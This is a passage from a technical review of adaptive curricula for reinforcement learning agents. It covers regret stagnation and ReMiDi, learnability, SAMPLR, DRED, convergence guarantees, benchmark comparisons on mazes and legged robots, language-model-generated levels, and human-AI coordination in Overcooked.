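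$$\pi'(a \mid \tau) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid \tau) & \text{if } \tau \in \mathcal{T}_\pi(\Theta') \\ \bar\pi(a \mid \tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here τ is the history of observations and actions so far, Θ′ is the set of levels the teacher has already used, and 𝒯 is the set of histories the old policy π can produce on them. The student is free to choose the new behavior π̄. The process repeats until the teacher has used every level.

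In the example, the first game fixes the student's behavior in the T-mazes, where it turns left or right with equal probability. The second game contains only ordinary mazes, which the student can tell apart from T-mazes. The student can therefore learn to solve the ordinary mazes while its regret in the T-mazes stays at 1.0.

Beukman and colleagues prove that each new game leaves regret unchanged on the levels from earlier games and never raises the maximum regret on the remaining levels. But the final policy may not be the best for those levels. For example, if a level looks like a T-maze up to the junction but always gives more reward on the left, the student must still turn at random.

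Applying minimax regret afresh in every situation can undo the original guarantee. Suppose an agent in level A or level B enters a room, also labeled A or B, that matches the level 99% of the time. It then bets $100 on which level it is in. Betting on the level that matches the room wins $98 on average in either level, so the regret is $2. But if we apply minimax regret again inside room A, we ignore how unlikely level B has become. Either bet could then have a regret of $200, so the agent bets at random, and its regret in the whole game rises to $100.

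### What ReMiDi achieved

Beukman and colleagues implement the rule in an algorithm called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). It runs robust PLR with one buffer for a fixed number of steps, then starts another buffer. The new buffer excludes any level on which the agent's whole episode could also have happened on a level in an earlier buffer. ReMiDi uses a single network throughout but trains it only on the parts of an episode that distinguish the level from earlier ones. This preserves the network's earlier behavior only approximately, because the same weights control its behavior everywhere.

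The experiments gave both ReMiDi and robust PLR the exact regret. When the teacher could choose between T-mazes and ordinary mazes, robust PLR trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on unseen ordinary ones. ReMiDi moved on to ordinary mazes and solved more of the test mazes. In another experiment, the teacher could blank out the agent's observations. Robust PLR almost always did so, though its agent still learned to solve many test mazes.

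A third test had 64 levers, one of them correct. The agent earned 1 for the correct lever and −1 for any other, and the teacher could reveal the answer or hide it. Hiding it multiplied the rewards by 10. An agent that guesses when the answer is hidden averages 10 × (1 − 63)/64, or about −9.7, so its regret is about 19.7. When the agent can see the answer, its regret is at most 2. Robust PLR therefore trained its agent almost entirely with the answer hidden, and the agent failed even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent always succeeded when it could see the answer and did as well as robust PLR's when it couldn't.

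The last test used four simulated robots. On some levels, the robot had to walk while the level changed the strength of its movements. On others, it had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The table shows the return for ordinary walking, averaged over ten runs.

| Method | Ant | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust PLR | −50 | −19 | 67 | 126 |
| Lowest-return levels | −49 | −16 | 86 | 148 |
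| ReMiDi | 257 | 321 | 193 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to cause regret stagnation, so the tests show that it can ruin a curriculum but not how common it is. They acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level. They also think that inaccurate regret estimates make it less severe, so it should matter more as the estimates improve. Mead and colleagues proposed one such improvement in 2026, a score that would also stay above zero in a T-maze, because the predicted return falls from 0 to −1 whenever the agent turns the wrong way.

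ReMiDi requires knowing which histories are possible on which levels. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their environments, but it would be much harder in a complex simulator. A game may never reach equilibrium, and the full procedure could require as many games as there are levels. Beukman and colleagues suggest stopping after a small number of games, such as four.

### Levels that depend on luck

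Learnability has a different weakness, since it can give its highest score to a level on which the agent cannot improve. If a fair coin decides whether each attempt succeeds, whatever the agent does, the success rate stays at 50% and learnability stays at its maximum of 0.25. A level that the agent solves 60% of the time, and could learn to master, scores only 0.24.

By default, SFL's buffer keeps the best fifth of the random levels it tests. If a fifth of all levels depended on a coin toss, they could fill most of the buffer, and only the random half of each training batch would reliably contain other levels. Rutherford and colleagues therefore limit SFL to deterministic environments where each attempt either succeeds or fails.

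The agent's exact regret on the coin toss is correctly 0, because no policy can succeed more than half the time. In a T-maze, however, regret compares the agent with a policy that always turns the correct way on that level.

Restricting SFL to deterministic environments doesn't rule out the T-maze problem, because each T-maze is deterministic. An agent that turns at random solves each one half the time, so both have a learnability of 0.25. But if the agent always turns left, it always solves the maze with the goal on the left and never solves the one with the goal on the right, so both scores fall to 0. A teacher that maximizes regret would then show the maze with the goal on the right until the agent became unpredictable again.

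*An Optimisation Framework* extends learnability to other kinds of reward by using the variance of the agent's returns. This extension is also limited to deterministic environments, since in stochastic ones luck alone can make returns vary.

### How a curriculum distorts the agent's beliefs

An adaptive curriculum can also teach the agent to misjudge how likely some conditions are. If the teacher often chooses icy roads, the agent may learn to drive as though ice were common. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. The shift is harmful when the agent has to act before it can find out the relevant fact. If the agent could see the ice, practicing on more icy roads wouldn't distort its choices in this way.

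In one experiment, the agent must eat either an apple or a banana without knowing which is correct on that level. Choosing the apple when it is correct earns a reward of 3, choosing the banana when it is correct earns 10, and a wrong choice earns nothing. The apple is correct on 70% of levels, so always choosing it earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, while always choosing the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3.0.

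An agent that always chooses the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so a regret-maximizing teacher replays apple levels. If apple levels make up 90% of training, always choosing the apple earns an average of 2.7 and always choosing the banana earns 1.0, so the agent switches to apples. Its regret on banana levels is then 10, and the teacher switches to replaying those. The minimax regret policy chooses the apple with probability 3/13. At the true level frequencies, it earns about 2.8, slightly less than always choosing the banana.

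The agent had to cross up to eight rooms and kick open locked doors before choosing a fruit. Domain randomization drew the correct fruit at its true frequency but didn't help the agent learn to cross the rooms, and its average return leveled off at about 1.0. Robust PLR did worst because its teacher kept changing which fruit was usually correct. The best method, which Jiang and colleagues call naive grounding, let the teacher choose the rooms but drew the correct fruit at its true frequency.

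Naive grounding limits what the agent can practice when the hidden fact affects the whole episode. For example, if the teacher can't choose icy roads more often, the agent gets little practice on ice. Jiang and colleagues' solution, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the teacher choose freely but corrects what the agent learns from each step.

1. The agent plays the replayed level and chooses an action.
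2. The program calculates how likely each hidden fact is, given the agent's history and the true frequencies.
3. It draws the hidden facts from these probabilities and copies the current physical state into a second simulator with those facts.
4. It carries out the action in the second simulator, and the agent trains on the resulting reward and next state.

Suppose 5% of real roads are icy, but the teacher makes half of its roads icy. The wheels slip early on 80% of icy roads and 10% of dry ones. After a slip, the true probability of ice is

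$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.30$$

In the teacher's levels, however, 89% of the roads with an early slip are icy. An agent trained directly on these levels would learn to drive far too cautiously after a slip. With SAMPLR, only about 30% of the training steps after a slip use an icy road.

Jiang and colleagues tested SAMPLR in CarRacing with patches of invisible ice. On average, about 6% of the track was icy under the true frequencies. The table shows average returns on Formula One circuits over ten runs.

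| Icy share of the track | Domain randomization | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR did as well as naive grounding at the true frequencies and better on very icy tracks, so the extra practice on ice didn't make its agent too cautious. Robust PLR's curriculum showed the agent less ice than random sampling did, the opposite of the bias in the icy-road example, probably because returns are higher on dry tracks and so regret can be larger there.

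SAMPLR has a stronger guarantee than random sampling if training reaches equilibrium. Its agent acts almost optimally under the true frequencies in the situations that arise on each level. An agent trained on random levels might average only 0.01 below the best possible score and still lose a full point on each level of a type that makes up 1% of the total.

To use SAMPLR, a developer must know the true frequencies and be able to set the simulator to any state. The teacher must also keep some chance of choosing every level that can occur in reality. Beukman and colleagues point out that regret stagnation violates this condition, because the teacher stops choosing ordinary mazes altogether.

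### When only a few hundred levels are available

The developer often doesn't know the true frequencies and has only a limited set of examples, such as scans of real rooms. An agent that trains repeatedly on the same levels may learn to recognize each one and recall what worked there. Garcin, Guo and colleagues studied this kind of overfitting in *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (2023), and Garcin, Doran and colleagues extended the work in *DRED* (2024).

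They start from an earlier bound on the generalization gap:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\, I(L;\pi)}$$

D is the width of the range of possible returns and |L| is the number of training levels. I(L;π) is the mutual information between the levels and the policy, which measures how much the agent's choices reveal about the level it is in. The bound falls if the agent trains on more levels or recognizes them less easily.

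To measure recognition in the 2024 study, Garcin and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify the current level from the agent's internal activity. With 200 Procgen levels per game, random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. The classifier was right 49% of the time after uniform sampling and 35% after PLR with its original score. They attribute the difference to the value network, which has to recognize each level to predict its return exactly. PLR rarely replays levels with small value errors, so it tends to avoid levels the agent has begun to memorize.

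This may help explain why PLR's gains varied so much between Procgen games. In BigFish, where PLR helped most, it cut the classifier's accuracy from 67% to 17%. In Maze, where the agent sees the full layout from the start, PLR barely helped and accuracy stayed above 65%. But preventing recognition isn't enough. When Garcin and colleagues favored the hardest levels to recognize, accuracy fell to 19%, but the agents learned less and did slightly worse on test levels than with uniform sampling.

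Generating new levels makes memorization harder, but the new levels may not resemble the ones the developer cares about. Garcin and colleagues illustrated this with mazes containing moss and lava. In the target mazes, moss was more common near the goal and lava far from it, so a good agent could use them as clues. A generator that places tiles at random removes these clues.

Data-regularized environment design (DRED) starts with 512 target mazes. A generative model learns to imitate these mazes and produces new ones by blending pairs of them. The agent practices mainly on the original mazes at first, then on more of the generated ones later in training. The table shows the average share of mazes solved over five runs. The unusual mazes had less moss or more lava, and the large ones had nine times the area.

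| Method | Training mazes | New target mazes | Unusual mazes | Large mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling of the 512 | 99% | 77% | 40% | 13% |
| PLR on the 512 | 100% | 79% | 45% | 10% |
| Domain randomization | 48% | 49% | 46% | 16% |
| Robust PLR | 28% | 29% | 19% | 2% |
| ACCEL | 34% | 36% | 31% | 6% |
| ACCEL, starting from the 512 | 66% | 57% | 41% | 13% |
| DRED with ACCEL's edits | 98% | 89% | 80% | 34% |
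| DRED with the generative model | 100% | 95% | 87% | 46% |

Sampling only the 512 mazes caused overfitting, while robust PLR and ACCEL drifted toward a different task. ACCEL's generalization gap was close to zero because its agent did equally badly on training and test mazes from the target distribution. Garcin and colleagues therefore introduced the shift gap, the agent's average return on the levels its curriculum selects minus its average return on the original training levels. ACCEL's shift gap was 0.66, and the highest possible return is about 1. The agent had learned to solve ACCEL's mazes, where moss was a poor guide to the goal.

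DRED's advantage comes more from early practice on the original mazes than from its generative model. DRED with ACCEL's edits differs from ACCEL started from the 512 original mazes only in emphasizing those mazes early in training. This emphasis raised the success rate on new target mazes from 57% to 89%, and the generative model added another 6 percentage points.

The comparison favors DRED because the target mazes follow a pattern that random generation destroys. Moving away from the original mazes may not be a problem for a developer who wants an agent that can handle any solvable layout. Selecting among existing levels can also cause such a shift. In the Procgen game Miner, PLR reduced the generalization gap mostly by lowering the agent's score on the training levels, from 12.6 to 11.3, while its test score hardly changed.

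### Does the teacher–student game converge?

The guarantees for PAIRED, robust PLR, SAMPLR and ReMiDi all assume that training reaches an equilibrium. In May 2025, *An Optimisation Framework* showed how to guarantee convergence to a weaker kind of equilibrium. Its method, called NCC (for "nonconvex-concave"), replaces the level generator with a list of probabilities y, one for each level in a finite set. The student's weights x and the teacher's probabilities y play the game

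$$\min_x \max_y \; \sum_i y_i\, s_i(x) - \alpha \sum_i y_i \log y_i$$

where sᵢ is the student's regret on level i. The second term rewards the teacher for spreading its choices, and α sets the size of this reward. For any fixed student, the teacher then has exactly one best response. If we ignore the minimum probability that the proof gives each level, the response is yᵢ ∝ exp(sᵢ/α).

Spreading the teacher's choices also reduces regret stagnation. Suppose the set contains the two T-mazes, each with a regret of 1.0, and one ordinary maze with a regret of 0.9. With α = 0.1, the teacher shows the ordinary maze about 16% of the time instead of never. With α = 0.02, it shows that maze only 0.3% of the time. Beukman and colleagues agree that spreading the choices can help, but they note that the teacher still favors levels from which the agent has nothing left to learn.

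The teacher learns much faster than the student, so its probabilities can stay close to the best response as the student changes. The proof assumes that rewards and episode lengths are bounded, and that the policy changes smoothly with its weights and always keeps some chance of acting at random. Under these assumptions, training eventually passes through a point where neither side can gain much from a small change. The student can therefore get stuck at a local optimum. An agent that almost never reaches a goal can also be at such a point without learning anything useful, because its gradient is close to zero.

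NCC's convergence guarantee covers exact regret and the minimax adversary's objective of lowering the student's return. It doesn't cover learnability, because the teacher's gain is then no longer the student's loss. The practical version of NCC also breaks some of the proof's assumptions because following them made the results worse. It outperformed earlier methods in two of three environments, but those results don't directly test the convergence theorem.

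## Do adaptive curricula give more robust agents than random sampling?

A convergence guarantee is of little use if the resulting agent handles unfamiliar levels no better than one trained on random levels. PAIRED beat domain randomization (DR) in the first maze experiments in 2020, as did robust PLR in 2021 and ACCEL in 2022 in later experiments. Subsequent comparisons are less consistent, partly because researchers count an agent's experience differently.

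### What does a fair comparison need?

Domain randomization (DR) trains the agent on every step it simulates. Robust PLR and ACCEL also play some levels only to score them, and PAIRED trains a second student that the developer later discards. The adaptive methods therefore simulate more steps than DR when every method gets the same number of updates, and robust PLR and ACCEL make fewer updates than DR when every method gets the same number of steps.

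Earlier programs often let the adaptive methods simulate more steps than random sampling. Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024) point out in *JaxUED* that these programs counted only the protagonist's steps for PAIRED, so it simulated twice its stated budget. The programs also counted replaying a batch of levels and scoring the edited copies as one update, which gave ACCEL more steps than DR or PLR.

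Methods can also be compared at equal computing time, but the result then depends on the software. In DCD, the original library for these methods, a standard run took 63 hours with DR and 119 with robust PLR. In JaxUED, with equal steps, DR took 1.5 hours and robust PLR 1.0, probably because playing a level takes less time there than updating the network.

The number of runs also affects how large a difference must be to count as significant. Suppose success rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With five runs per method, two averages must differ by about 7 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. This falls to about 5 points with ten runs per method.

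Finally, the agents need tests on both random and held-out levels, because the two can rank the same methods very differently.

### Do the early maze results hold up?

In *minimax*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) rewrote the maze benchmark so that training runs entirely on a graphics processor. This cut a DR run to 3 hours and a robust PLR run to 5. They tuned each method separately, including DR, then trained each one ten times for 30,000 updates per run.

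JaxUED is a second rewrite. Coward and colleagues also ran each method ten times, but gave them all the same settings where possible and the same budget of about 246 million steps, including steps that only score levels. PAIRED is the one exception in the table, with twice as many steps. The figures are average success rates on held-out mazes.

| Source of the result | DR | PAIRED | Robust PLR | ACCEL |
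|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCD, the original library | 62% | 52% | 71% | 75% |
| Jiang and colleagues, minimax library | 55% | 63% | 82% | 83% |
| Coward and colleagues, up to 60 walls | 69% | 61% | 66% | 72% |
| Coward and colleagues, up to 25 walls | 54% | 17% | 46% | Not reported |

In the minimax library, robust PLR and ACCEL beat domain randomization (DR) by more than 25 points. In JaxUED, no method clearly beat DR. ACCEL and the original PLR both had solve rates of 72%, 3 points higher than DR, but their results varied by 5 to 8 points between runs. With 25 walls, DR had the highest average. Coward and colleagues call its lead significant, but DR was only 7 points ahead of the original PLR, and the results of both methods varied by more than that between runs.

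The libraries differ in their budgets, tuning and handling of DR, and it is hard to tell which difference matters most. In PLR programs, the agent plays each maze for a fixed number of steps and restarts the same maze whenever it finishes. An agent that needs 40 steps therefore completes the maze six times in a 256-step block and is cut off during its seventh attempt. Earlier libraries did the same for DR, but JaxUED draws a new maze after every episode and lets unfinished episodes continue, so its DR agent sees more mazes in the same number of steps.

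The published minimax figures also changed. Coward and colleagues quote success rates of 70% for robust PLR and 73% for ACCEL, but the current version of the minimax paper reports 82% and 83%. The higher figures may come from corrected code, since Jiang and colleagues thank two researchers for finding important bugs in the first release. JaxUED's replay methods roughly matched the older figures, and almost all of the difference from those figures was in DR's results.

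The minimax experiments also suggest that developers can get some of the benefit without a better curriculum. Increasing the number of parallel mazes from 32 to 2,048 substantially raised success rates on the test mazes. Larger batches give less noisy gradients, so the agents needed fewer updates to reach a given success rate, although they needed more environment steps. Where simulation takes little compute, a developer can therefore compensate for some uninformative levels by simulating more levels.

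PAIRED has the weakest results in the mazes. *Unsupervised Environment Design for Zero-Shot Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, an undated project description, states that well-tuned domain randomization (DR) usually beats PAIRED. It also reports a reproduction in which replay methods matched or beat DR.

### Fourteen curricula on five robots

The broadest comparison so far is the October 2026 benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues. They trained five simulated four-legged robots with each of fourteen curricula, five times per combination, for a total of 350 runs. The robots were the W01-TEK (built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology), the Unitree Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour and Boston Dynamics' Spot. Each run lasted 300 million steps for the W01-TEK and about a billion for the others, including steps used only to score levels. PAIRED again simulated twice as many steps.

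The eight terrain parameters control the slope, the height and width of stairs, the size and spacing of bumps, the size and height of blocks, and the width of trenches. The policy doesn't observe the terrain directly and has to react to readings from the robot's body. But the value network gets a small map of the ground ahead, so it can tell levels apart better than the value network in JaxNav could. An attempt succeeds if the robot doesn't fall and ends far enough from where it started.

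To make easier versions of a level θ, the program moves all its parameters toward flat ground:

$$\theta_d = \theta_{\text{flat}} + d\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{flat}})$$

The main test used 2,048 random levels at a moderate difficulty of d = 0.25, which reduces a 12-degree slope with 4 cm blocks to a 3-degree slope with 1 cm blocks. The held-out test used stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks in regular patterns that none of the methods trained on.

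Two of the fourteen curricula are controls that draw easier levels at random, regardless of the robot's performance. One trains only at a difficulty of 0.1, and the other draws a new difficulty between 0 and 1 for each level. Both fit the definition of DR because their distributions never change, but the benchmark uses that name only for uniform sampling over the full range.

Rudin and colleagues introduced another curriculum, from robotics, in 2021. Gilewicz and colleagues describe it as the de facto standard for training legged robots. Their version draws 256 random terrains and keeps them for the whole run. Each terrain has eleven versions, from flat to full difficulty, and starts at one of the six easiest. If at least half of the 32 copies of the robot succeed, they move to the next harder version. If they cover less than half the distance their speed commands call for, they move to an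 easier one. Copies that pass the hardest version continue at a random difficulty. The curriculum needs no regret estimate and uses at most 256 × 11 = 2,816 levels.

The table shows success rates on moderate random levels, followed by those on held-out terrain.

| Method | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR, full range | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
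| Random easy levels | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
| Random mixed difficulty | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 |
| Terrain curriculum | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |
| Robust PLR | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 86.3 / 55.9 | 45.1 / 40.5 | 22.0 / 24.8 | 31.1 / 45.2 | 17.0 / 15.4 |
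| ACCEL | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 / 50.4 | 28.9 / 37.3 | 11.3 / 10.0 | 23.0 / 27.1 | 17.6 / 14.9 |

Gilewicz and colleagues compared the methods for each robot on random levels at three difficulties and on held-out terrain, for 20 comparisons in all. The top group in each comparison contains the method with the best average and every method that was not significantly worse. The terrain curriculum was in 13 of the top groups, ACCEL was in 11, and PAIRED was in one, for Spot. DR over the full range and robust PLR were in none.

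### Easier levels or adaptation?

In tests of the Go1 on moderate random levels, robust PLR beat DR by 11 points, but training on random easy levels beat DR by 27 points and did about as well as the terrain curriculum. Training on easy levels also helped on the hardest quarter of the test levels, where the success rates were 27% for DR, 41% for robust PLR, 60% for easy levels and 61% for the terrain curriculum.

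The moderate test is closer to the controls' training levels than to DR's. But the control trained only on easy levels also beat DR on full-difficulty random levels, which are exactly what DR trains on. On the Go1, the easy control solved 13.2% of these levels, the DR agent solved 3.9%, and the terrain curriculum's agent solved 19.1%.

The DR agents on the Go1 and Barkour had learned to walk. On flat ground, Barkour's DR agent succeeded in 91% of attempts and its easy-level agent in 93%. The large difference on rough ground must therefore come from a skill that agents learn poorly when they train on the full range.

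That skill may be crossing trenches. Trench widths are drawn between 0 and 6 cm and are almost never exactly zero, so practically every random level contains trenches. Most are too wide for these robots to cross, and making a level easier narrows its trenches. The table shows the widest trench each agent crossed in at least half its attempts and its success rate on moderate random levels.

| Method | Go1: trench | Go1: success | Barkour: trench | Barkour: success |
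|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR, full range | 0 cm | 34.9% | 0 cm | 20.9% |
| Robust PLR | 0 cm | 45.9% | 0 cm | 33.5% |
| Random mixed difficulty | 2.0 cm | 61.2% | 0 cm | 36.4% |
| ACCEL | 0.8 cm | 53.7% | 1.0 cm | 54.7% |
| Random easy levels | 2.1 cm | 61.6% | 1.5 cm | 59.5% |
| Terrain curriculum | 2.1 cm | 62.3% | 1.4 cm | 60.1% |

For both robots, the agents that could cross narrow trenches solved far more random levels. This fits the idea that a robot learns little from an obstacle it almost never gets past, even if it could learn to cross a smaller one. This is only a correlation, and a version of the benchmark without trenches would test the explanation directly.

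Trenches matter less on held-out terrain, where they appear in only one of seven families. Training only on easy levels did worse there than the terrain curriculum, with a success rate of 38.6% versus 45.8% on the Go1. The agent trained on easy levels could climb stairs up to 3.5 cm high and the curriculum's agent up to 4.1 cm, so easy practice prepared the robot less well for a single large obstacle.

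Comparing the terrain curriculum with random mixed difficulty is the cleanest test of adaptation, because both shrink full-range levels in the same way but only the curriculum uses the robot's success to set the difficulty. The table splits the curriculum's gain over DR on held-out terrain into two steps, in percentage points.

| Change | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
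| From the full range to random mixed difficulty | 6.0 | 12.3 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| From random mixed difficulty to the terrain curriculum | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 8.6 | 0.1 |

On every robot, replacing one fixed distribution with another helped more than adding adaptation. The adaptive method in this comparison added a substantial amount only on Barkour. Other adaptive methods did better elsewhere, with ACCEL beating random mixed difficulty by about 6 points on the Go2 and 5 on Spot. But picking the best adaptive method for each robot after seeing the results exaggerates how much a developer could expect to gain.

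These controls depend on knowing what an easy level looks like, which is simple for terrain but harder for a game with many interacting rules. Robust PLR works without that information, drawing from the same full range as DR and finding the useful levels itself. On held-out terrain, it beat DR by 8 points on the Go1 and 15 on Barkour, and scoring levels by learnability instead of PVL raised the gains to 10 and 23. Selection can therefore help considerably when nobody has adjusted the range.

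Learning progress, the score that did well on ANYmal D, gave mixed results on the other two robots. When ACCEL ranked levels by it, the Go1 agent had the highest average on moderate random levels, at 64.0%, but reached only 40.4% on held-out terrain. The Barkour agent solved 59.0% of the random levels and 30.1% of the held-out ones. These results resemble those of the easy control, so the score may have kept the robots on easy terrain for too long.

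### When do the ranges suit the robot?

On the W01-TEK, the robot for which Gilewicz and colleagues chose the parameter ranges, all but one of the methods solved between 80% and 91% of the moderate random levels, and DR was within 7 points of the best. The same ranges were much harder for the Go1 and Barkour, where DR was 29 and 39 points behind the best method. This agrees with the earlier result from Furelos-Blanco and colleagues, whose DR agent caught up once most of its tasks were solvable.

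The advantage of a good curriculum doesn't keep growing as the levels get harder. On Spot, where no agent learned to cross a trench, all fourteen methods solved between 14% and 18% of the moderate levels.

Many of the full-difficulty levels for the Go2, Barkour and Spot were solvable, even though success rates on them were very low. Gilewicz and colleagues also calculated success on only the levels that at least one of a robot's 70 trained agents had solved. For ACCEL on the Go2, this restriction raised the success rate from 4.4% to 8.6%, so about half of the levels must have been solved at least once. Many of these were still far too hard for a typical agent, and a teacher with only a few attempts at each level could easily mistake them for impossible ones.

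### How far to trust the robot benchmark

Whether a method is in the top group depends on how much the runs vary. On the W01-TEK, PAIRED with two-way imitation averaged only 70.3% on moderate random levels but was in the top group because its standard deviation was 26 points. Random easy levels averaged 90.2% but were not in the group because their results varied so little that a 1-point gap to the best method was significant. On the Go2, the robot never learned to walk in some runs, which made it hard to tell the methods apart.

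Gilewicz and colleagues did not correct their tests for the number of comparisons. Comparing the best of fourteen methods with the other thirteen on 20 sets of levels takes 260 tests. If all the methods were equally good, about 13 of these tests would look significant by chance, and somewhat more because each test uses the method that happened to score highest. Chance can't explain the 27-point gap between DR and easy levels on the Go1, but it may explain some of the small differences among the top methods.

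The speed commands also limit what any agent can score. Some commands make the robot turn as it walks, so even a robot that followed them perfectly wouldn't always get far enough from the start. On flat ground, the limit is about 70% for the Go1 and Go2, 62% for Spot and 95% for Barkour. The best Go1 agents scored 61% to 64% on moderate levels, which is close to their limit, so the limit may hide differences between them.

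All the results come from one PPO learner with fixed training budgets. On the Go1 and Barkour, success rates were still rising after a billion steps, so longer training could change how the methods rank. Some methods also differ from their original versions. For example, the learnability version uses PLR's buffer, so its results test SFL's learnability score but not the whole method.

No single method was reliable across all five robots. PAIRED with two-way imitation had the best result on Spot's held-out terrain, 23.2%, but solved only 0.2% of moderate levels on the Go2. For a developer who doesn't have the resources to compare methods, the terrain curriculum looks like the safest starting point in this benchmark, and random mixed difficulty is a low-effort baseline to test it against.

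### Letting a language model write the levels

Selecting levels can't help much if they don't differ in useful ways. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, from February 2026, shows this in Craftax, a survival game with randomly generated worlds. The player has to gather materials and make better tools and armor before exploring the dangerous lower floors. A new random seed changes the layout of terrain and resources, but not the order in which the player must learn these skills.

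The paper compared PLR, SFL and DR with an ordinary PPO agent that played a new random world in every episode. DR here reused a set of worlds for a while before drawing new ones. Each method had 2 billion steps and eight runs. None of the three beat the ordinary agent, whose average return was 41.59 on 1,024 new worlds. SFL made fewer updates than the others because it used some of its steps only to score worlds, but the basic problem was probably that no seed produces an easier version of a late-game task.

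The paper's own method, DiCode, has a language model write new levels as short programs. A program can give the player better equipment, weaken enemies or set a particular goal.

1. The program looks for an earlier level that the agent solves at least half the time and that has no variant the agent solves in at least a quarter of attempts. Among these, it favors levels with high learnability.
2. The language model receives a description of this level and the agent's success rates, and describes a new variant.
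3. The model writes code for the variant, and a short trial run removes programs that crash.
4. The agent trains on new variants, replayed levels and the ordinary game, which always gets 20% of the steps.

DiCode's average return was 48.55, about 17% higher than the ordinary agent's. The difference was larger for skills that depend on other skills. DiCode's agent made iron armor in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline. It also defeated a gnome warrior in 15% of episodes, while no baseline ever defeated one.

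Adaptation was essential here. When the model received no information about the agent or its earlier levels, the return fell to 41.12, slightly below the ordinary agent's. Because that test removed both the success rates and the earlier levels, it doesn't show which mattered more. When the model could choose a goal but not change the world, the return was 42.82. Choosing the earlier level at random lowered the return only to 46.44, but the agent then almost never defeated the gnome warrior.

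DiCode differs from random sampling in more than how it chooses levels. It also gets a language model's knowledge of how games work, instructions and example programs from the researchers, and a bonus reward for reaching each level's goal. Its step budget doesn't count the language model's computation. The test worlds came from the game's normal generator, so the results show that the agent learned the game better, but not that it can cope with unusual worlds.

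### Coordinating with people

An agent may also have to adapt to unfamiliar partners. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) uses Overcooked, a game in which two players share a kitchen and a reward for serving soup. The researchers generated 6,000 kitchens and used a path-finding algorithm to keep only those in which the players could reach everything they needed.

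Their method trains the agent with earlier versions of itself as partners. It favors the combinations of kitchen and partner that produce the lowest return, the same criterion a minimax adversary uses. This can work, as in the JaxNav experiment that favored failures, because a solvability check has already removed the impossible levels.

The researchers tested the agents in five new kitchens, first with a program that imitates human players. Over three training runs, the low-return curriculum beat DR, robust PLR and MAESTRO, a 2023 method that extends robust PLR to choose opponents as well as levels. With 20 human players, its agent had the highest average reward in every kitchen except the hardest. The players also rated that agent as the most cooperative.

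These results don't show how much of the advantage over DR came from choosing kitchens, because the new method's agent practiced with a range of its past versions, while the DR agent practiced only with a copy of itself. The comparison with MAESTRO is fairer because both methods use past versions of the agent as partners.

When the agents played with one another, robust PLR and MAESTRO did worse than random sampling. You et al. conclude that regret is unsuitable for cooperation. But both methods estimated regret with PVL, which often gives high scores to levels the agent already handles well, and MAESTRO's buffer filled with easier kitchens during training. The poor results could therefore be due to regret itself or to this estimate of it. You et al. acknowledge that favoring low returns can also select combinations that are too hard to learn from, and they plan to try learnability.

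### What about physical robots?

Physical robots have provided little direct evidence on this question. The policy that Li and colleagues trained with learning progress also worked on a real ANYmal D, but showing that the curriculum made it more robust would require running a policy trained on random terrain over the same ground.

Developers often combine the two approaches. Li and colleagues, who developed SHED, describe DR as still foundational for transferring policies from simulation to reality. Gilewicz and colleagues compared curricula that control only the terrain. For some robots, including the W01-TEK, training also randomly varied physical properties such as friction and body mass, whichever method chose the terrain. DR did poorly there as a way to choose terrain, but the benchmark doesn't test how well it prepares a robot for uncertain physics.

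Differences between simulated terrain and real ground can also affect the comparison. The benchmark stores the height of the ground at points 5 cm apart, scaled for body size. A 2 cm trench appears only where it contains one of these points, and the simulated surface then slopes down to that point instead of dropping straight. The ability to cross narrow trenches seems to explain much of the difference between the methods on random levels, but it may not transfer to a real robot, because a real trench would be a continuous slot with vertical sides.

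## Do these curricula teach the agent the intended goal?

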